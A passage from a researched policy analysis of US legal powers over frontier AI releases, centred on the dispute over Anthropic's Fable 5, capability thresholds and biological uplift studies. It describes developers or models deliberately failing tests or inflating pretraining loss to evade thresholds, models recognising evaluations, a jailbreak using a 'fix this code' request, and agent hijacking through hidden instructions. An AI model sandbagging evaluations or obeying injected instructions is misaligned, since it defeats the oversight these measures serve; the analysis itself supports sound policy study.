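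The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had been saying the same things for years without retaliation, and Hegseth acted only when the contract talks failed. The majority also decided that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

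Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. The majority's timeline persuasively explains why the dispute started when it did. It doesn't explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and tried to cut the company off from the Pentagon's other suppliers, and Lin's account is stronger on that point.

The § 4713 designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November,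 the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The designation did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to private customers, and it could not have stopped the release of Mythos or Fable 5. But Anthropic says it cost the company billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in the first week of June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Trump signed the order for a voluntary review that same week, so every developer deciding whether to volunteer had a recent example of how much business a company could lose in a dispute with the government.

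National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let agencies use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Officials would need to stretch the majority's reasoning to cover a refusal to delay a release, since that refusal doesn't change how a product works for the Pentagon.

### Why an executive order is not enough

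An executive order cannot create new power over private companies, so Trump could not have set up a permit system by order alone. The main precedent is from 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure.

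Officials can't always rely on a broad phrase in an old statute to justify a new power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an environmental rule that would have shifted the country's electricity generation away from coal. For the same reason, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation.

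The June letter had several features that make courts suspicious under the major questions doctrine. It was a new use of export controls, it disrupted a very widely used product, and it seemed to rely on a power over remote access that the House had only recently voted to add. But the doctrine may be weaker in matters of national security. In the tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that it should not apply to foreign affairs. A developer would have a better chance of using it against a rule for domestic releases than against export controls or sanctions.

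### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment may protect some parts of a model from regulation. The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program, and the government required an export licence before he could put its source code online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It also found that officials had too much discretion over the licence.

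The decision is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued another. It was also narrow, because the panel protected source code, which people can read, but not all software. Weights are long lists of numbers that only a computer can read. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

They expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model itself speech rights. Even the protection for people's text is uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

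If a court treated a release as speech, a licensing system could still survive. Mark and Scher would classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. The usual standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, and requires a fast decision, prompt access to a court and a censor who must justify the ban. The June letter would have done badly on this test because it set no end date and the regulation behind it presumed that officials would deny any licence.

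Research papers have much stronger legal protection than models. Mark and Scher argue that an order classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A government could therefore find it easier to stop a company from posting a model's weights than to stop a scientist from publishing the method for training it.

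### When a request becomes coercion

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment bars officials from using threats against private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pushed insurers to stop doing business with it. She had allegedly told one insurer that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Court held that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. To decide whether an official has made such a threat, judges look at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

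Some of this fits Lutnick's reported warning to Sam Altman about GPT-5.6, which came soon after the order against Anthropic. But *Vullo* protects speech, so OpenAI would have to show either that the release was itself speech or that officials were punishing the company for its opinions. The officials, however, seem to have wanted time for testing.

Anthropic would have had a stronger claim. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the administration first asked the company to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and used export controls after it refused. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to his decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. A court could see these facts as evidence of retaliation, although the weakness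 that Amazon reported gave Commerce a separate reason to act.

A remedy for coercion is also hard to get. A company that gives in to a request usually wants to keep good relations with the officials who made it, so it has little reason to sue. Even the NRA's victory was limited, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

### How much review would a court give?

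Judges defer on national security partly because they lack officials' expertise and access to intelligence, and partly because the Constitution makes the president responsible for the armed forces. They also worry about the harm a mistaken ruling could do. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation of Anthropic, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology during an active conflict, in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet considered whether the designation was lawful.

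Deference affects how closely judges look at the evidence. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference but compared its stated reasons with what officials had said and done at the time. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because he thought such rhetoric seldom helps a court decide whether an action is lawful. According to Anthropic's petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also excused procedural errors because it thought a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If other courts accept this reasoning, officials who have made up their minds will have less reason to hear from a company before acting.

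Export controls get even less scrutiny. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to consult the public before making rules, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts most actions under the statute from both provisions, but not penalties and some related orders. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation partly because it was arbitrary, but a judge could not set aside a letter like the one Anthropic received in June on that ground.

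A company could still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation or denial of due process. It could also argue that officials had acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside their legal powers, but this is very difficult to prove. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The D.C. Circuit had applied a similarly strict test in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), when a Chinese company unsuccessfully challenged its place on an export blacklist.

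Commerce might have won a lawsuit over Fable 5 even if it had misread export law, as long as the law did not plainly forbid its reading. The best argument against Commerce would probably have been that it skipped the interagency process in § 4817. ECRA itself requires that process, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove the requirement.

The table shows how the four powers apply to a hosted American model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities, and to open-weight models.

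| Power | Hosted model, cyber danger | Hosted model, biological danger | Open-weight model | Can it stop a purely domestic release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Could bar service to foreign users; the 2015 emergency may supply the finding | Could bar service to foreign users; the 1994 emergency may supply the finding | Could target transfers abroad, but the Berman Amendment may protect finished weights | Probably not, without a foreign interest |
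| Executive Order 13873 | No, if the developer is American | No, if the developer is American | Could restrict business use of a Chinese model, but not recall copies | No, if the developer is American |
| Defense Production Act | Priority access for the government; possible reporting duties | The same, perhaps with a lower reporting threshold, as in 2023 | Possible reporting before release | Only with a doubtful finding of scarcity |
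| Purchasing power | Testing as a contract term; exclusion from government work | The same | Little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government | No, except through commercial pressure |

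## How do officials decide that a capability is a security matter?

American officials have not published a test for when a model's ability becomes a security matter. The NSA's threshold is classified, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick named a risk in his June letter to Anthropic but gave no measurement. The available methods are well known, however. Officials can count the computation that went into a model, score it on a set of tasks, measure how much it helps an attacker, or ask experts. These methods can give opposite answers for the same model, as largely happened with Fable 5. The government worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic asked what the reported jailbreak added to tools people already had.

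### Training compute

A developer can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in both Biden's 2023 reporting requirement and the 2025 export rule on model weights. The Trump administration has withdrawn both.

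Regulators liked this measure because they could apply it before a model existed. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see which companies were planning them and roughly predict the results, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. But the measure works only while scale is the main source of new capabilities.

By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that a frontier model would take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They included models that advanced the frontier, although it isn't clear whether Fable 5 was one of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks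 a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, because training methods are improving so quickly. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model, according to the research group Epoch AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10<sup>25</sup>, and two bills in Congress, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would use that figure to pause the development of advanced models, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. A lower threshold would cover more models, but officials still couldn't use it to determine whether a model is good at hacking, chemistry or neither. It also might not cover a small specialised model such as Google's Gemini 3.5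 Flash Cyber.

Compute thresholds are also easy to evade. A developer can stop a training run just below the threshold, or move computation into work that the rule may not count, such as using a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. Developers also do these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so officials would struggle to prove evasion.

### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what training produces instead of what goes into it. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Evaluators take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next and average −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the loss,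 or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from prediction, so progress in prediction is what should be tracked. OpenAI's figures give this some support. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects another group of such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

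Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A single number for general ability is also practical, because it doesn't max out as quickly as an exam score and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

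Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but objected to basing a limit on it. One problem is that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table uses the losses and capability scores reported by 机器之心. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and the limit of 0.89 is invented.

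| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Would a limit of 0.89 allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, but the figures make it look serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not accelerated to match.

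Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it ends a training run. Customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss, so they wouldn't notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of a developer training a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to some tokens that actually occur, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

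Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. He cited an automated audit of four Claude models, in which the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly conceded, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining are harder to monitor because they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

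Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a start. They think it would slow development and that developers and auditors could amend the standard as they found loopholes. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could catch up very quickly if someone lifted or broke it.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measures its loss on held-out parts of its internal code, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761. Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2 on different data, so the two numbers can't be used to tell which model is better. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models also divide text into tokens differently. A shared test set would solve part of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

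Perplexity reflects general ability and can't separate hacking from other skills, so even a perfect measure of it would be a poor basis for security regulation by capability. Officials could still use it to decide when to run more specific tests. Kaplan's alternative uses it in roughly this way, as an early warning alongside tests of finished models and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

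### Benchmark scores

A benchmark tests the finished model on a fixed set of tasks, so its results reflect gains from any stage of training. It can also target one danger, for example by testing whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a set of programs. The NSA's order calls for this kind of benchmarking process.

Fixed tests become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Every leading model would soon pass a 90% threshold on such a test, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them. Officials would have to keep writing harder tests and deciding how scores on each new test relate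 to the old threshold.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model with debugging tools and a week of computing time will probably find flaws that it would miss in a single reply. Anthropic, for instance, compared capability scores using the best internal set-up for Claude but the public set-up for OpenAI's models, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Companies usually inflate benchmark scores to impress customers, by training on similar questions. Under a security threshold, they would want a low score. They could give officials a version with poor tools, or train the model to fail a recognisable type of question. Kaplan thinks general capability is harder to hide than perplexity, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. That's true of coding ability, which customers buy, but less true of the ability to write attack code, which most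 customers wouldn't miss.

### Uplift

Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has access to a model with a group that has only other tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment that measures how much a model increases novices' success rate in a simulated attack, compared with working without it.

An invented example shows how uplift and raw capability can diverge. Officials give moderately skilled attackers 100 hacking tasks. In January, attackers using the best freely available tools complete 50. Officials decide that a model is a security matter if attackers who use it complete at least 60, which in January means an uplift of at least ten tasks.

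| What officials test | Tasks completed with the model | With other tools only | Uplift | Raw threshold of 60 | Uplift threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A without safeguards, January | 75 | 50 | 25 | Above | Above |
| Model A with safeguards, January | 52 | 50 | 2 | Below | Below |
| Model A with safeguards and a narrow jailbreak, January | 55 | 50 | 5 | Below | Below |
| Model B without safeguards, December | 75 | 70 | 5 | Above | Below |
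| Model C without safeguards, on 100 tasks against factory control systems | 40 | 10 | 30 | Below | Above |

Model B is exactly as capable as Model A, but by December a free model already lets attackers complete 70 tasks, so restricting B would achieve much less than restricting A. Model C fails most of its tasks and falls below the raw threshold, although it quadruples what attackers can do in a field where other tools are poor. Model A is above both thresholds or below both, depending on whether officials test it with its safeguards.

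Uplift is the most relevant of these measures and probably the hardest to get right. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a result for novices may not hold for professional hackers. A developer can lower the apparent uplift by choosing participants who gain little from the model, or by comparing it with very strong alternatives. If each developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, six releases in a row could each add five tasks, staying under a threshold of ten while adding 30 in total.

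A sensible comparison would therefore include only tools that officials can't take away, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It would exclude a rival's hosted model, because officials could restrict that too.

### Expert judgement

Someone still has to choose the test tasks and decide how much uplift is too much. Experts can also consider information that tests of the model don't cover, such as intelligence about which foreign groups are trying to get the model. But their conclusions depend on what evidence they see and on who chose them.

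A developer can influence what evidence outsiders see about a capability. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

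That assessment was about the speed of AI research, but officials judging hacking ability would face the same difficulty. Outsiders would have even less information, because Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to disclose that it has left something out.

### ECRA's criteria and the NSA's threshold

Congress gave the Commerce Department a different kind of test in section 4817 of ECRA, the provision on emerging technology that Lutnick cited in June. Officials have to identify technologies that are essential to national security, and in doing so consider:

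- how far the technology has developed in foreign countries;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well the controls would limit its spread to foreign countries.

These criteria make officials ask whether a control would do more good than harm, rather than how dangerous the technology is. The statute addresses danger with the words "essential to the national security" but gives no scale for measuring it. The criteria resemble uplift in one way, since a technology that other countries already have is a weaker candidate for control. The process includes public notice and comment, so companies can dispute officials' answers.

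The NSA's threshold seems to depend only on what a model can do. The order (Federal Register, 2026) refers to a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and contains no instruction to consider foreign competitors or the drawbacks of a restriction. The threshold might therefore cover a model even if a Chinese developer had put an equivalent online for anyone to download. This omission matters less while the designation leads only to a voluntary review.

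When Trump signed the order, researchers at IAPS, a think tank, noted that it left open which factors would set the threshold and how much of this the public would learn. According to attendees at an August briefing, the later framework refers to "state-of-the-art capabilities". This standard compares a model with other frontier models rather than with what attackers already have. Read literally, it would drop a dangerous model from review as soon as competitors overtook it.

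Companies can decline the review, but Breaking Defense pointed out that nothing lets them opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. It quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as complaining that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". The NSA might not get an unreleased model without the developer's help, but it could test the public version like any other customer.

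Tech Policy Press listed the classified standard among the order's gaps in transparency and accountability. Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training models to fail them, and a published list of tasks might show foreign intelligence services which attacks worry the NSA. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the type of test, the level of attacker they have in mind and the tools they compare a model with. Without these details, a developer that disagrees with a designation has nothing specific to dispute.

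### The missing definition of "super intelligence"

A new legal definition could in theory have drawn a public line between capabilities that are security matters and those that are not. Executive Order 14434, the September order on the term "Super Intelligence", gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the proposal must assess whether the definition should modify or replace the existing one for AI, and recommend any further action needed to put it into effect.

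No proposed text appears to have become public by early December, and the order doesn't specify whether it will, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). For now, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition is useless as a security threshold because it covers a spam filter as well as Mythos. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and if it chose a narrower one, every law that uses the term could apply to a different group of products.

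### What CAISI has published

CAISI has published some evaluations, but its most useful public figures are older than the models in the 2026 disputes. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. This test measures safeguards, and a model that does well on it can still be very good at hacking.

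Earlier work by the centre, under its former name, showed how much a result depends on the testers. In January 2025 it reported on attempts to hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in material the agent was handling. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks the testers designed for that model worked 81% of the time. A developer that tried only the older attack would have thought its agent much safer than it was.

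Anthropic reported in June that the centre had reached a favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, but there is no public record of the success rate, the attacks tried or the hours spent on the assessment.

### The factual dispute over Fable 5

The two sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how much this mattered. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, officials were concerned that the models' hacking abilities would become available "to people who shouldn't have them". On this view, Fable 5 was a cyber weapon that the jailbreak had made usable.

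Anthropic responded on the day of the order that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws and gave users "no Mythos-specific uplift". The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

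Much of the disagreement comes from whether people test a model with or without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Without safeguards, Fable 5 would therefore exceed almost any reasonable cyber threshold. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 offered no unique offensive abilities when its safeguards were working. The company set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a jailbreak could get past a filter and still reach only ordinary defensive work.

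Anthropic distinguishes a jailbreak of this minor kind from a universal one, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testing before launch had not produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably find one. An official could reasonably object that the public has a dangerous model protected by a safeguard its maker expects to fail. Anthropic replied that it didn't rely on a single safeguard. It also kept customer data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse and shut it down, and it tried to make any universal jailbreak very expensive to produce.

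GPT-5.5 is a poor comparison for showing that an ability is harmless, because by May it had reportedly matched the model that first alarmed Washington. Kimi K2.7 is a better one, because its developer, Moonshot, has generally published the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and the Commerce Department can't take copies back. The result for Haiku 4.5 is also strong evidence that the demonstrated exploit was nothing special. However, Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself, and it gave no figures for how many attempts or how much guidance each model needed. Guidance matters because confirming a flaw is usually much easier once someone has pointed to the right code.

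Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, considered the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defence, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. Many of them presumably wanted the model for their own work, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that work also makes them good judges of whether the model's output was unusual.

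In June, Anthropic began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two and fairly low on the third, since the researchers needed several manual steps. It would score higher on the fourth, because asking a model to "fix this code" takes no special knowledge. The criteria apply to individual jailbreaks, so officials who worry about the next one would need a separate test for the model itself.

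On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak that Amazon found, but evidence about one jailbreak doesn't settle the harder question of whether Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. Neither side has published a direct test, which would give similar groups of attackers the same unfamiliar software. One group would use Fable 5 with the most effective known jailbreaks, another would use Mythos 5, and a third would use only open-weight models. If the first group did about as well as the third, the safeguards were working.

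ECRA's criteria would have made officials consider more than the jailbreak. Kimi K2.7's results suggest that foreign developers already had the ability the jailbreak demonstrated, though not necessarily everything Mythos 5 could do. Controlling that ability would therefore have done little to limit its spread, but controlling the bare model might have helped, particularly if, as Tom's Hardware reported, a Chinese group had obtained access. The security leaders were worried about the effect on American development. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised their letter, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

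## Could the same review cover biological and chemical capabilities?

Only part of the review would carry over. Government testers could check a new model's biology and chemistry abilities while they test its hacking ability, and CAISI already does some of this by agreement with developers. The review's short delay, which gives trusted partners time to prepare, would achieve much less. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but nobody can protect a population against an unknown disease in a month or two. To be useful, a restriction on dangerous biological abilities would probably have to last for years and depend on who the user is.

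The June order covers only hacking, though the unpublished August framework may go further.

### What a short delay achieves

A delay helps against hacking because defenders can use the new model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would find. A company writes a patch once and sends it to millions of machines. Testers can measure much of a model's hacking ability on a computer, by giving it real software to attack and seeing whether the attack works. The organisations that most need early access are also easy to name, because a fairly small number of companies and foundations maintain the software that runs on much of the world's equipment.

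Biological defences take far longer to develop than software patches. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine 335 days later, which was extraordinarily fast. If a defence takes that long and its makers start on the first day of the 43-day wait in the earlier example, the public goes without protection for 292 days after the model's release instead of 335, about 13% less. With the same wait, a software flaw that takes 20 days to patch would be fixed before the release.

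Even this comparison understates the difficulty of biological defence, because the vaccine makers knew which virus they were fighting. A test showing that a model is good at virology doesn't identify a pathogen to prepare for. Chemical defences, such as detectors, protective equipment and stocks of antidotes, also depend on factories and budgets.

One biological defence can be patched like other software. Many companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some of this software missed. The team had warned the suppliers in confidence, and the upgraded software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. But the upgrade took months, so it would not have fitted into a 30-day review.

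### Trusted researchers instead of trusted partners

Biology also has no short list of obvious partners. The people who would benefit from a strong model work in universities, hospitals, start-ups and drug companies in many countries, and some of their questions resemble those from a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of research on snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous request would also block a lot of medical research.

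Anthropic controls access to biological capabilities by vetting users. It says Fable 5.1 blocks high-risk biology for the general public, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those blocks for people and organisations in its Life Sciences Verification Program. The decision about whom to admit matters much more here than under the June order, because a verified biologist gets abilities that the public may never get, whereas a trusted partner under the order gets a model some weeks before everyone else.

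### What the experiments have found

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). These scores don't show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represent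 the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

This result surprised the forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without.

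The AI group did make more progress. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the results are consistent with either no benefit or a fairly large one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

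AI helps people much more when they only have to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biosecurity-related problems to 10 novices without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

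Britain's AI Security Institute reported a similar gain. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is more worrying than Hong's result.

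Models therefore seemed to help much more with planning than with hands-on work, at least in 2025. Officials might restrict a model if they relied on the written tests but release it if they relied on Hong's trial. Both American studies also used models far weaker than Mythos 5, so they are poor evidence about the models a review would now cover.

A 30-day review couldn't repeat Hong's trial, whose laboratory work alone took 57 days. Hacking trials with people are slow too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. But a hacking test without people can at least produce a working attack on real software, whereas a good answer about biology doesn't show that a person could use it successfully.

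### Experts, companies' own tests and chemistry

Trials with novices may also miss the danger of models helping experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its thresholds. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

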